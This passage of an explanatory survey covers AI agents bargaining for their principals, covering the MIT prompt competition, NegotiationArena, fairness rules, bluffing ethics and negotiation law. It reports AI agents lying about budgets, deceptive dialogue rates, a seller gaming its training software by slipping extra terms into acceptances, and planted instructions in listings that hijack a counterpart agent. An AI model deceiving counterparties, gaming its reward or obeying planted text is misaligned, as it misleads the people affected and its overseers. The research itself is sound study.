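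When an agent can choose among several partners, rewarding it only for its own gain may still lead it toward deals that create more surplus. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller trained to negotiate with three buyers who have different hidden budgets. The buyer with the largest budget can pay the most, and selling to that buyer also creates the most surplus. But the seller's reward stops rising at the list price, so if two buyers can both afford that price, the seller has no reason to find out which of them values the product more.

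### What happens to honesty

None of these rewards takes honesty into account. In one example from Liu, Chen and colleagues, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 but told the seller that it could "go no higher" than $30, and got the product for $30. Many people would consider this an ordinary bluff, but the formula would have rewarded a false claim about a competitor's price in the same way.

Tabacof and Joglekar found that a seller could exploit the training software by adding new terms to the message in which it accepted the buyer's offer. The software would close the deal on those terms even though the buyer had never agreed to them. The final test ignored such additions, but the smallest seller, trained at ten times the original learning rate, still attached them to 56% of its acceptances, compared with at most 5% for untrained sellers. A firm whose agent did this to a real customer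 could face a dispute over what the two had agreed.

RLHF doesn't reliably prevent deception either. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had models hold conversations, such as a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. Models trained with RLHF were deceptive at an average rate of 43%. This figure doesn't compare the same models before and after RLHF, so it doesn't show whether RLHF made them more or less honest.

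Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a model with a reward that penalised deception, and report 77.6% less of it than in other instruction-tuned models. They measure deception by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, as judged by another language model, so they can catch a seller who says nothing false but lets the buyer assume that the house has a garage. Developers who add such a penalty to a bargaining reward have to decide which beliefs count. If beliefs about the seller's lowest price count, the penalty will discourage bluffing as well as lies about the house.

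## Experiments on prompting

Few principals can retrain a model, but anyone who deploys one can write its instructions. Researchers study several kinds of instruction, which they call strategic prompting. A *style* sets the tone, such as warm or tough. A *tactic* is a particular move, such as opening with a high price or asking which terms matter most to the other side. A *procedure* tells the agent what to work out before it writes. PieArena's scaffolding, for example, has the agent list its limits before the negotiation and plan each turn.

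Real prompts often mix all three. "Therapist 2.0", an entry in a competition at MIT, told its agent to build rapport above all else, to open with an extreme offer, and to check, before considering any offer, whether its goal was a higher or lower price. When a prompt like this does well, its score alone can't show which part helped.

### The MIT competition

Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan of MIT and their colleagues ran the competition online in February 2025 and published the results in the journal PNAS. According to MIT Sloan's announcement, *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), people from more than 40 countries took part and their agents held over 180,000 negotiations.

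Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In a preliminary round, the agents of 254 entrants haggled over a used table. Entrants then saw their results and could revise their prompts, and 197 submitted a prompt for the final round. In that round, each agent negotiated with every other agent, in both roles, in three scenarios, which covered the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. This gave each agent 392 negotiations per scenario, so a good average can't be due to a lucky draw of opponents.

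In the chair sale, the buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120 and the seller could sell theirs to a shop for $40, so a deal between them created a surplus of $80. In the two contracts, agents earned points for each term, and each side got 500 points if they failed to agree.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate the warmth and dominance of every prompt from 0 to 100. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and attention to the other side's needs. Dominance meant assertiveness, as well as tactics such as making a strong opening offer and using one's outside option. One of the researchers independently scored a fifth of the prompts and largely agreed with GPT-4.5 (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement). A prompt could score high on both, as Therapist 2.0 did with 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. "The Art of the Deal", which instructed its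 agent to win by pressure and deceit, got 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance.

### What warmth and dominance changed

The table shows the researchers' estimates of how much more or less an agent would win if its prompt scored 50 points higher on one scale and everything else, including the opponent's style, stayed the same. In the columns for all attempts, a failed negotiation counts as $0 or 500 points. Estimates marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

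| Negotiation | Average won per attempt | Warmth +50, all attempts | Warmth +50, completed deals | Dominance +50, all attempts | Dominance +50, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | −$1 (n.s.) | +$0.50 (n.s.) |
| Used chair | $28 | +$3 | −$1 (n.s.) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | +26 (n.s.) | +28 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +228 | −88 | −17 (n.s.) | +10 (n.s.) |

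Warm agents won more on average in all four negotiations because they completed more deals. In the deals they completed, they won less or about the same. Agents reached agreement in only 63% of rental negotiations and 69% of employment negotiations, and the estimates imply that 50 more points of warmth raised these rates by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. MIT Sloan reports that warm agents "consistently outperformed" ruthless ones, which is true of the averages that include negotiations that ended without a deal.

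The effect on joint value has the same explanation. An extra 50 points of warmth raised the average joint value of a rental negotiation by about 520 points, but had no detectable effect on the joint value of completed contracts. In the employment negotiation, completed contracts had an average joint value of about 4,290 points, with a standard deviation of about 90, while a failed negotiation was worth 1,000. An agent that closed 84% of its deals, the highest rate in that negotiation, would therefore average about 3,760 points, and one that closed 44%, the lowest, about 2,450. These estimates nearly match the actual range of averages, 2,457 to 3,772. The competition therefore provides strong evidence about which prompts avoid a breakdown, but very little about which ones help an agent find a better trade.

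After each negotiation, the agents also rated their satisfaction with it and with their counterpart on a seven-point scale. An extra 50 points of warmth raised the other side's rating by 0.25 for the chair and by around half a point in the other negotiations, again mostly because more negotiations ended in a deal. Ratings after a deal averaged about 5.7, and the agent's warmth changed this average by less than 0.03. All of these ratings came from language models. A model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with those of people who had taken part in other negotiations, so human counterparts might care more about tone.

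Dominance clearly raised an agent's average winnings only in the sale of the chair, where 50 more points of dominance added $3, out of a surplus of $80. Too much dominance could also lose a sale. In one negotiation, The Art of the Deal insisted on $140 for the chair, although the buyer had offered $120, the shop's price. The buyer left, and the seller lost a possible gain of $80. Therapist 2.0 opened at $150 and sold the chair for $126 with a small cushion included. It negotiated more flexibly, but it was also lucky to meet a buyer that paid more than the shop's price.

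Nobody assigned the styles at random, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways. One entry was only an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible, and it scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. A few entries like this would make cold prompts look worse than they are. The published statistics imply that the two style scores explain only about a tenth of the differences between agents' average winnings in the price negotiations and about a quarter in the contract negotiations. Tactics, procedures and other differences in wording presumably account for most of the rest.

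Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants expected ruthless agents to win. After seeing their first-round results, those who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average, although the warmer agents had done better. Walsh also reports Curhan's caveat that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating even if the other behaves badly. This makes sense if warmth helps mainly by stopping the other side from leaving.

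### Preparation and tricks

The overall winner, "NegoMate", had a prompt that told the agent to work out its objectives, the importance of each issue, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining. NegoMate ranked first for points won, second for the other side's satisfaction and third for joint value.

One prompt's success isn't enough to show that the preparation caused it. Testing that would require running NegoMate with and without the preparation, as Zhu and colleagues did with the scaffolding in PieArena.

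Another entry exploited a weakness peculiar to AI agents by tricking its opponents into revealing the worst deal they would accept. It came second for value claimed but in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction. Walsh notes that people would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate. The tactic could therefore lose most of its value against a person, or against an agent trained to resist such tricks.

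### Begging and insults in 2024

An earlier experiment seemed to show that emotional tactics work well on language models. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which models play bargaining games. They had GPT-4 play against itself. The first player always had ordinary instructions. The second either had ordinary instructions, was told to beg and pretend to be desperate, or was told to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each version played 80 games in each of three settings: exchanging two resources, dividing $100, and haggling over an object that cost the seller 40 units of money and was worth 60 to the buyer.

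The researchers report that pretending to be desperate could raise an agent's payoff by 20%. Insults were riskier. When dividing the $100, the insulting player got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, whereas a player with ordinary instructions almost never did. But the insulting player's average payoff was still about $49, much the same as with ordinary instructions, because the players sometimes failed to agree and got nothing. The win rate excluded those games, so choosing an agent by its win rate would have favored insults even though they earned the principal no more money.

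GPT-4 may have been easy to exploit because it tended to propose a price close to the midpoint of the last two offers, so an opponent could move the price in the opponent's favour with an extreme offer. Bianchi and colleagues also found that the seller's opening price strongly predicted the final price, with a correlation of 0.72. This may partly reflect the seller's costs rather than the effect of the first offer, because the researchers varied those costs between games, and a seller with higher costs has reason to open and settle higher.

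In another test, the object was worth about ten times as much to the buyer as it cost the seller. GPT-4 offered more than the seller's asking price in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. A change of style may do little for an agent that tends to meet in the middle even when the other side is asking for less than that.

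It isn't clear how much later models yield to begging. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) used desperate and aggressive personas in a game with the same costs and values. In one transcript, a desperate seller pleads with a "cutthroat" buyer. In its private notes, the buyer describes the emotional appeal as a likely tactic but adds that the seller might walk away if pushed any further, so the pleading may still have had some effect. Better evidence comes from the buyer-training experiment of Liu, Chen and colleagues, in which begging sellers barely lowered GPT-5.4's score. The games differ, but the 20% gain against GPT-4 is probably a poor estimate of what begging would gain now.

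### When both sides use the same prompt

Bianchi and colleagues gave the special instructions to only one side, so they didn't test what happens when both sides use them. Some advantages would disappear in that case. Suppose two agents negotiating over the chair always settle midway between their opening offers. If the buyer opens at $60 and the seller at $100, they agree on $80. If the seller opens at $140 instead, the price rises to $100. But if the buyer also responds by opening at $20, the price returns to $80.

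The MIT competition allows a rough test of this, because the researchers estimated the effects of both sides' styles. Among completed sales of the chair, an agent's price was about $4 better when its own dominance score was 50 points higher, and about $4 worse when its opponent's was. Dominance therefore moved money from one principal to the other, and neither would gain if both agents became more dominant by the same amount.

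In completed deals, warmth also shifted points from the warmer agent to its opponent. In the rental negotiation, an agent lost 88 points if its own prompt was 50 points warmer and gained 84 if its opponent's was. Across all attempts, including those that failed, it gained 228 points from its own extra warmth and 325 from its opponent's. If both prompts were 50 points warmer, each side would gain about 550 points on an average of 1,900, almost entirely because fewer negotiations would fail. This estimate assumes, as the researchers' analysis did, that the two effects add up. Still, it looks as though everyone could benefit from using warmer prompts, at least while many negotiations fail.

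Warmth can add much less when nearly all negotiations already succeed. A completed rental contract was worth about 2,735 points to each side on average, and no deal was worth 500. If 50 more points of warmth still lowered an agent's payoff by 88 points per deal, an agent that already closed 96% of its deals would have to close all of them to break even. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, newer models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. An instruction to be warmer might therefore have helped GPT-4o-mini in 2025 but could now cost a stronger agent's principal money. Someone who will deal with the same supplier again may accept that loss to build goodwill.

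Prompts that help agents find better contracts would have more lasting value, because both sides could keep the gain even if everyone used the prompts. The obvious way to find such contracts is to ask about priorities. In the MIT competition, agents with 50 more points of warmth asked about 0.2 more questions per message, but their contracts didn't have a higher joint value. They may have asked the wrong questions, or agents that asked few questions may already have found most of the available trades in these two contracts.

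### Why the office markets found so little effect of tone

In Anthropic's two office markets, instructions had less effect than the choice of model, and sellers in Project Deal who asked their agents to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices. These markets and the MIT competition measured different things, which may explain why their results appear to conflict.

The competition compared complete prompts that entrants had days to refine, including very good and very bad ones. In the chair negotiation, the agents' average winnings ranged from about $10 to $49, but most were much closer together, and the standard deviation was under $5, about 6% of the surplus. Project Deal compared employees who had asked for aggressive bargaining in a short interview with those who hadn't. The MIT dominance scores also counted choosing a strong opening offer, whereas Anthropic's adjustment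 for asking prices may have removed part of that tactic's effect from its estimate.

The opponents differed too. GPT-4o-mini agents failed to agree in about a third of the final round's negotiations, which left a lot of room for a friendly manner to increase the number of deals. Claude agents trading among colleagues may rarely have driven each other away, though Anthropic's figures don't show how many negotiations broke down.

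The number of issues probably matters less, even though contracts with several terms give agents more chances to trade concessions. Adding 50 points of warmth raised an agent's average gain over its outside option by 11% to 16% in the MIT price negotiations and by 10% to 16% in the contracts. Having too few issues to trade therefore doesn't explain why tone had so little effect on the sale of snowboards and ping-pong balls.

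Project Deal was also too small to detect an effect of the size found at MIT, where dominance brought a $3 gain on an $80 surplus, or just under 4%. If a typical sale in the office market created $20 of surplus, the same effect would be worth about 75 cents. The margin of error for aggressive buyers was roughly $4, so even an effect several times larger could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Comparing the effects of prompts and models

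The MIT competition can't show whether a better prompt helps more than a better model, because every agent used the same model. The researchers also made prompts unusually influential. They chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed instructions closely, and they told each agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. A commercial agent would normally keep its existing negotiating behaviour.

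The choice of which prompts and models to compare also affects how important each appears. Adding an instruction to negotiate badly makes prompts look more important, and adding a tiny model does the same for models. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) re-ran a benchmark in which several parties with different interests negotiate a single agreement. Larger models generally did better, and small ones, such as a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, struggled to reach acceptable deals. The study still concludes that prompt design "remains crucial".

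Prompts can also change how models compare with each other. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) found that results on the same benchmark depended heavily on its ablation settings, which determine which parts of the set-up are included. It concludes that any rigorous comparison of models must account for those settings. However, prompts asking for particular kinds of strategic behaviour produced similar trends in GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different developer.

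Other instructions help one model much more than another. Microsoft's instructions to push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's scores but hardly changed GPT-4.1's. A model's default behaviour may be part of the reason. In their house-sale experiment, Shah and colleagues classified 30% of people's strategies as active listening and empathetic probing, compared with less than 5% for each of the four small models they tested, including GPT-4o-mini. Because GPT-4o-mini rarely does this on its own, telling it to be warm and curious would presumably add more than giving the same instruction to a model that already asks good questions.

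Researchers could compare prompts and models more fairly by collecting prompts from ordinary customers and testing each one on several models those customers might realistically buy. Each pairing of prompt and model would play both roles against the same opponents, and failed negotiations would count in the results. This would show how much a customer gains from a better prompt or a better model, and whether a prompt that works well on one model still works on another.

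## What counts as fair bargaining and what as manipulation

One prompt in the MIT competition did well by tricking other agents into revealing their limits. Many people would call that unfair even if the resulting prices were reasonable. They would be objecting to the *process*, or how an agent reaches a deal, while someone who thinks $38 is too little for a bike is objecting to the *outcome*. Process and outcome need separate standards because a seller can lie and still end up with an even split, and an honest but weak agent can sell the bike for $38.

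### Three ways to divide the gains

Nash's rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, is one standard for a fair outcome. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). Their rule gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, which is what it would gain from the best deal the other side would still accept. The simplest rule gives both sides the same gain over their outside options.

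When the bike's seller would take as little as $30 and the buyer would pay up to $80, all three rules give $55, because every dollar one side loses goes to the other. The rules can differ when the parties can't simply pay each other. In the job offer with two issues, for example, if the employer's other applicant withdraws, the employer gets 0 points without a deal instead of 30, while the candidate's outside option is still worth 30.

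| Rule | Deal | Candidate's gain | Employer's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Candidate gets the date, employer the location | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Candidate gets the date and about a fifth of the location | 34 | 48 | 82 |
| Equal gains | Candidate gets the date and three eighths of the location | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |

Nash's rule picks the same trade as before, so the candidate gains nothing from the employer having nobody else to hire. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule shifts the trade in the candidate's favour, because the employer would now accept almost anything and the candidate's maximum gain rises from 40 points to 50. The employer could gain up to 70, and each side gets 68% of its maximum. Equal gains favour the candidate even more, but they reduce the joint surplus because the employer gives up three points for each one the candidate wins.

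The equal-gains rule also requires both sides to measure their gains on a common scale. If the employer doubled all the numbers on its score sheet, the first two rules would still choose the same deals, but the equal-gains rule would give the candidate 64% of the location instead of 38%, although nobody's preferences had changed. Measuring both sides' gains in dollars avoids this problem, unless a dollar matters much more to one of them.

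All three rules take each side's outside options as given, so a candidate who has no other offer and owes rent gets worse terms than one with two offers. Anyone who thinks this is unfair will object to all three.

Applying the rules also requires knowing the true outside options. If the bike's seller falsely claims a limit of $60 and a mediator believes it, an equal split gives a price of $70. That looks fair, but the seller gets $40 of the actual $50 surplus.

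### Whether a bluff wrongs anyone

Albert Carr gave the best-known defence of bluffing in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968). He compared business to poker, where players expect each other to bluff and think no worse of someone who does it well, but would throw out a player who hid an ace up his sleeve. In Carr's view, business has its own rules, largely set by law, and a false statement isn't a lie if everyone understands that nobody expects the truth.

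This is persuasive because the players have consented. They accepted the risk of a bluff when they sat down to play, and they are free to bluff in return. An honest player who refuses to bluff mostly loses money to the others.

Richard Shell, who teaches negotiation, describes three schools of bargaining ethics in *Bargaining for Advantage* (1999). The poker school follows Carr and permits anything legal. The idealist school applies the same standards to bargaining as to the rest of life, so its members don't lie, although they may decline to answer a question. The pragmatist school avoids lying when there is a workable alternative, because a negotiator who gets caught loses trust and future deals.

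The pragmatist argument against lying is unusually strong for AI agents. A person who sells one bike to a stranger may never face consequences for a lie, but a developer whose model bargains for millions of people has more to lose, because a well-publicised lie would give everyone a reason to distrust every copy of the model.

Critics of bluffing think the lie is wrong even if nobody finds out. In *The Ethics of Lying in Negotiations* (1990), the law professor Gerald Wetlaufer examined lawyers' usual excuses for lying and found most of them unpersuasive. A seller who falsely says "I can't take less than $60" wants the buyer to believe it. If the buyer pays $65 instead of $50, the seller has gained $15 from a false belief they created. The fact that sellers often bluff doesn't do much to excuse it, since the bluff earned money only because this buyer believed it.

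Defenders of bluffing can reply that a poker bluff also works on an opponent who doesn't believe it but can't rule it out, and that a buyer can knowingly take that risk. They can also call bluffing self-defence, because a seller who hesitates when asked for the lowest price has already revealed something. That excuse is weaker for an AI agent, which can refuse to discuss limits in the same words in every negotiation, so that its refusal reveals nothing.

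Carr's argument also depends on everyone knowing the rules of the game. Two procurement managers probably know them, but a customer whose agent is haggling with a retailer's agent for the first time may have no idea which tactics are normal between such agents, and the conventions could change quickly. Qian and colleagues warn that people who learn that models concede easily may bargain more aggressively, and that repeated dealings with highly extractive agents may weaken people's own norms of fairness.

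### Three accounts of manipulation

Some tactics seem wrong because they are manipulative, even though they contain no lie. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

One answer is that manipulation is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a version of this in *Online Manipulation* (2019), but they also require that the influence exploit a weakness in how the person makes decisions. Secrecy matters because people who notice a trick can usually correct for it. But a guilt trip can seem manipulative even when it is obvious to its victim, and plenty of secrecy is innocent, such as when a negotiator opens at $140 without explaining why.

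If exploiting a weakness is enough to make a tactic manipulative, the guilt trip is manipulation. This account also explains why the same plea can be harmless to one person and manipulative to another who is lonely or exhausted. But most hard bargaining exploits some weakness. In Rubinstein's model, the patient side gains from the other's impatience, and few people would call that manipulation. The account is more plausible if it covers only weaknesses of judgement, such as a tendency to panic, and not weak bargaining positions.

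Cass Sunstein, in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), treats an influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Flashing countdowns and flattery fit this definition well, but an invented rival offer doesn't, because the buyer may still reason soundly from the false information. One can either treat such lies as a separate wrong or stretch the definition to cover them.

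### What the law allows

The American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, which most American states have adopted in some form, forbid a lawyer to knowingly "make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person" (Rule 4.1(a)). The rule still "permits a degree of guile", as Todd writes for the District of Columbia's bar association. Its second comment says that, by convention in negotiation, a lawyer's claims about what something is worth or what the client would settle for don't normally count as statements of material fact.

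The law firm Stinson discusses a lawyer who has authority to pay $15 a share and wants to say that $12 is "all I will offer". Stinson reads the comment as implying that negotiators don't expect anyone to rely on such statements. This is Carr's argument in the form of a professional rule. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) gives an example of what is not allowed, in which a lawyer overstates a cost that is actually $20 per employee.

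The rule restricts what lawyers say more than what they leave unsaid. Its first comment, quoted in course materials from the University of Texas School of Law, states that a lawyer generally has no duty to inform the other side of relevant facts. But the version published by Washington Courts adds that misleading statements that are partly true can count as misrepresentations, as can omissions equivalent to a false statement.

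The boundary is not always clear. An article from the State Bar of Arizona considers a lawyer whose injured client, according to a new prognosis, won't need expensive care after all. The lawyer is not allowed to claim that the client will still need it, but it is less certain whether the lawyer may stay silent while the other side wrongly assumes so. An AI agent could easily face the same question when it notices that its counterpart has misread a product description.

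Rule 4.1 binds only lawyers, and only when they know that a statement is false, but the law of misrepresentation applies to everyone. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, a party can cancel a contract if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation led them to agree and they were justified in relying on it. A material misstatement can be enough even if the person who made it believed it. So a principal can't necessarily hold the other party to a deal by explaining that the model made up a fact by accident.

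A firm also cannot easily avoid responsibility for what its software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The same harm requirement applies to a second ban, on systems that exploit people's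 age, disability, or social or economic situation.

An agent that bluffs a buyer into paying $15 too much for a bike would almost certainly fall short of that threshold. A sales agent that talked people with dementia out of their savings would much more clearly meet it. The bans also refer to the behaviour of persons, so it is unclear how they apply when one program deceives another and the principal only finds out later.

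### Six tactics under the same tests

An agent's own description of a tactic doesn't help classify it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for a client's project sometimes admitted to deception but excused it as "bluffing", which one agent called a "standard and expected practice". The table instead classifies tactics by the standards above. Its three columns on manipulation show whether each tactic counts as manipulation under each account, and several entries are debatable.

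| Tactic | Carr's view | Critics of bluffing | Manipulation: hidden influence | Manipulation: exploited weakness | Manipulation: bypassed reasoning | Rule 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a reservation price | Fair | Fair | No | No | No | Allowed |
| Misstating it | Fair | Unfair | Yes | Usually not | No | Allowed |
| Inventing a rival offer | Depends on the law | Unfair | Yes | Usually not | No | Forbidden if material |
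| Inventing a deadline | Depends on the law | Unfair | Yes | Often | Partly | Depends on the claim |
| Playing on sympathy with a true story | Fair | Usually fair | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Allowed |
| Planting instructions for the other agent | Unfair | Unfair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not clearly covered |

(The column on hidden influence asks only whether the tactic depends on concealing something about how it works. Susser and colleagues' full definition would also require an exploited weakness.)

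The standards agree that an agent may withhold its reservation price but may not plant instructions. Withholding is harmless only while the agent simply stays silent. A seller who truthfully mentions turning down $60 last month, but omits that the brakes still worked then, is telling a misleading half-truth.

Planted instructions are text that the other side's agent may mistake for orders from its own principal, such as a hidden line in a product listing that tells it to accept the asking price. They can let one side make the other side's decisions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests whether personal agents represent their users faithfully, includes this tactic among those the agents have to withstand. Rule 4.1 fits the tactic badly because an instruction isn't exactly a false statement, but Washington's comments point to a separate rule for other kinds of dishonest conduct.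 An ordinary question like "What is the lowest you would take?" is different because the agent can recognise that it comes from the other side and refuse to answer.

The sharpest disagreement is over misstating a reservation price, which Carr and Rule 4.1 permit and the critics condemn. AI agents weaken the case for permitting it, because the rule assumes that negotiators don't rely on each other's stated reservation prices. That may be roughly true of experienced lawyers, but a model may take such a statement at face value.

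The law punishes a seller for inventing a rival offer but not for lying about their limit, though both can have the same effect on the price. "Someone has offered me $60" and "I won't take less than $60" may both lead the buyer to offer $65. A critic would call the law inconsistent, but there is a practical reason for the distinction. A rival offer either exists or doesn't, and the seller could produce it as evidence, whereas a seller's limit is partly a decision that can change at any moment.

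American courts have treated false rival offers as fraud. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord told a tenant that someone else had offered $10,000 a year in rent. The tenant agreed to pay that much and later alleged that there had been no genuine offer. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed the tenant to sue for deceit. Since Carr accepts the law as part of the rules of the game, his argument shouldn't protect a seller who invents a rival offer.

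Whether a deadline is fair depends largely on its wording. A seller who says "I want an answer by six" is announcing a choice and can make the deadline real by walking away at six, whereas "Another buyer is coming at six" is a factual claim that is false if no buyer is coming. EU consumer law forbids traders to rush a consumer's decision by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. Even though an AI agent can answer in seconds, a false deadline can stop it from checking with the person it represents.

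Playing on sympathy is the hardest tactic to classify. Nobody would have believed the cowboy agent's story about the holes in its boots. But if an agent wrote in an ordinary voice that its principal had just lost her job when she hadn't, it would be lying about an outside fact. If she had lost her job, the plea would give the seller a genuine reason to charge less, since people are entitled to be kind. Even true sad stories look more like manipulation when an agent tries out hundreds of them and learns which one makes lonely sellers give in. EU consumer law forbids traders to tell consumers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy, even if this is true.

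### Which tactics people accept

Carr's argument depends on what people expect, so surveys of negotiators are relevant to it. In *Extending and testing a five factor model*, Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue had MBA students on a negotiation course rate how appropriate 30 deceptive tactics were, from 1 to 7. The ratings fell into five groups: traditional competitive bargaining, attacks on an opponent's network, misrepresentation and lying, misuse of information, and false promises. The mediator Pollack describes the first group as generally accepted.

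*Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics* (1998), an earlier survey of business students, also found five groups of tactics, which were much the same in two samples. Schweitzer (2005) cites that research as evidence that negotiators generally agree on which tactics are acceptable. The findings give some support to the idea of shared rules, at least among business students, but they don't show that a first-time house buyer knows those rules. People may also accept a tactic on a questionnaire that they would resent in a real sale.

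People may also allow an agent to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked participants how far they endorsed tactics such as lying, withholding information and emotional manipulation. Some answered for themselves, while others were instructing a software agent. Novices were more comfortable with deception when an agent would carry it out, but experienced negotiators were comfortable with questionable tactics in both cases.

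This went against earlier experiments by Celso de Melo and colleagues, who found that people treated others more fairly when they programmed an agent to act for them than when they dealt with others directly. People's past experience of negotiating may partly explain the difference. In the last study by Mell and colleagues, participants chose their agent's ethical settings, negotiated once with someone else's agent, and could then change the settings before their own agent bargained for real money. Those who had faced a tough negotiator became much more willing to let their agent lie and manipulate emotions. A few aggressive agents could therefore lead other people to make their own agents less honest.

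People may judge an agent's selfishness more harshly than a person's. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In the first, participants rated the appropriateness of 11 ways to split £10 when the recipient could not refuse. They could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of. Participants judged a model's offers on someone's behalf less appropriate than a person's, although the most common rating didn't change. In the second experiment, where the recipient could refuse, they thought it more appropriate to refuse a machine's offer than a person's. They did not object more when a machine, rather than a person, refused an offer for its principal.

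Neither experiment involved haggling or lies, but they suggest that a firm whose agent presses for a lopsided deal shouldn't expect the other side to blame the software and accept.

### When one side has a far stronger model

An agent can follow every honesty rule and still take most of the surplus because its opponent is weak. Employees in Project Deal lost a few dollars per item when the weaker model represented them, and their fairness ratings didn't reflect the loss.

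There is a good case that using a more skilled agent to get a better deal isn't unfair. People have long been free to hire a better lawyer. The stronger side has told no lies, and the weaker side still does better than it would without a deal, as long as its agent respects its limit. A rule against skilled bargaining would also discourage agents that find better trades for both sides.

The analogy with lawyers fails in one respect. Someone who faces an expensive lawyer usually knows it, and can hire one too or walk away. A seller whose weak agent gets $38 for a bike usually can't tell that a better one would have got $65. Carr's argument relies on consent, and a seller who doesn't know this has consented only in a weak sense. EU transparency rules don't solve the problem, since people who are told that they are dealing with an AI system still don't know how good it is.

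How the stronger agent wins also matters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a strategy in which an agent finds a flaw in its counterpart and builds its bargaining around it, and notes that a stronger agent is better placed to do this. Suppose a buyer's agent discovers that the seller's agent always proposes the midpoint of the last two offers, so it opens at $1. The seller's agent then concedes without learning anything about what the bike is worth or who else might buy it. This exploits a weakness of judgement and is arguably manipulation. If the seller's agent concedes because the buyer's agent has shown it three cheaper bikes, the buyer's agent has bargained well.

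On this view, using a much stronger model isn't unfair in itself, but hiding the gap from the people it affects can be. The stronger side often can't disclose the gap because it doesn't know which model it is facing. The weaker agent's provider knows which model the agent uses, so a duty to warn customers would fit that provider better.

Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human representatives, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article on the company's plans. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their client.

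Rules against ruthless bargaining would do less. In the September book trade among 201 employees, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. Realtid reports that ruthlessness improved an agent's result by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved it by about 0.12, six times as much.

### Anthropic asks the lawyers

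In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about such questions. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* attributes the report to two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, who said the company wanted to understand how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes. Anthropic declined to comment, so the details are unconfirmed.

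The company is reportedly working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how an agent can judge whether to trust another agent without becoming steadily more suspicious.

Lawyers are an odd model for honest agents because their rules permit some lies. If Anthropic copied Rule 4.1 and its comments exactly, Claude could not invent a rival offer but could lie about the most its principal would pay. Anthropic would have to decide whether to adopt that exception, which rests on what experienced lawyers expect of each other.

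Another idea is a digitally signed document that confirms the agent's instructions, objectives and the rules it must follow. It could reveal the rules while keeping the price limit private. A seller's agent could then verify that the buyer's agent has orders not to invent rival offers, but it would still have to trust the model to obey them.

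## Evidence of lying and manipulation in AI negotiations

Rules against invented rival offers are hard to enforce in a real market, because usually only the seller knows whether the other buyer exists. Lies are easier to find in an experiment, because the researchers write each agent's instructions and can compare its true limit and outside option with what it tells the other side.

### How researchers audit a transcript

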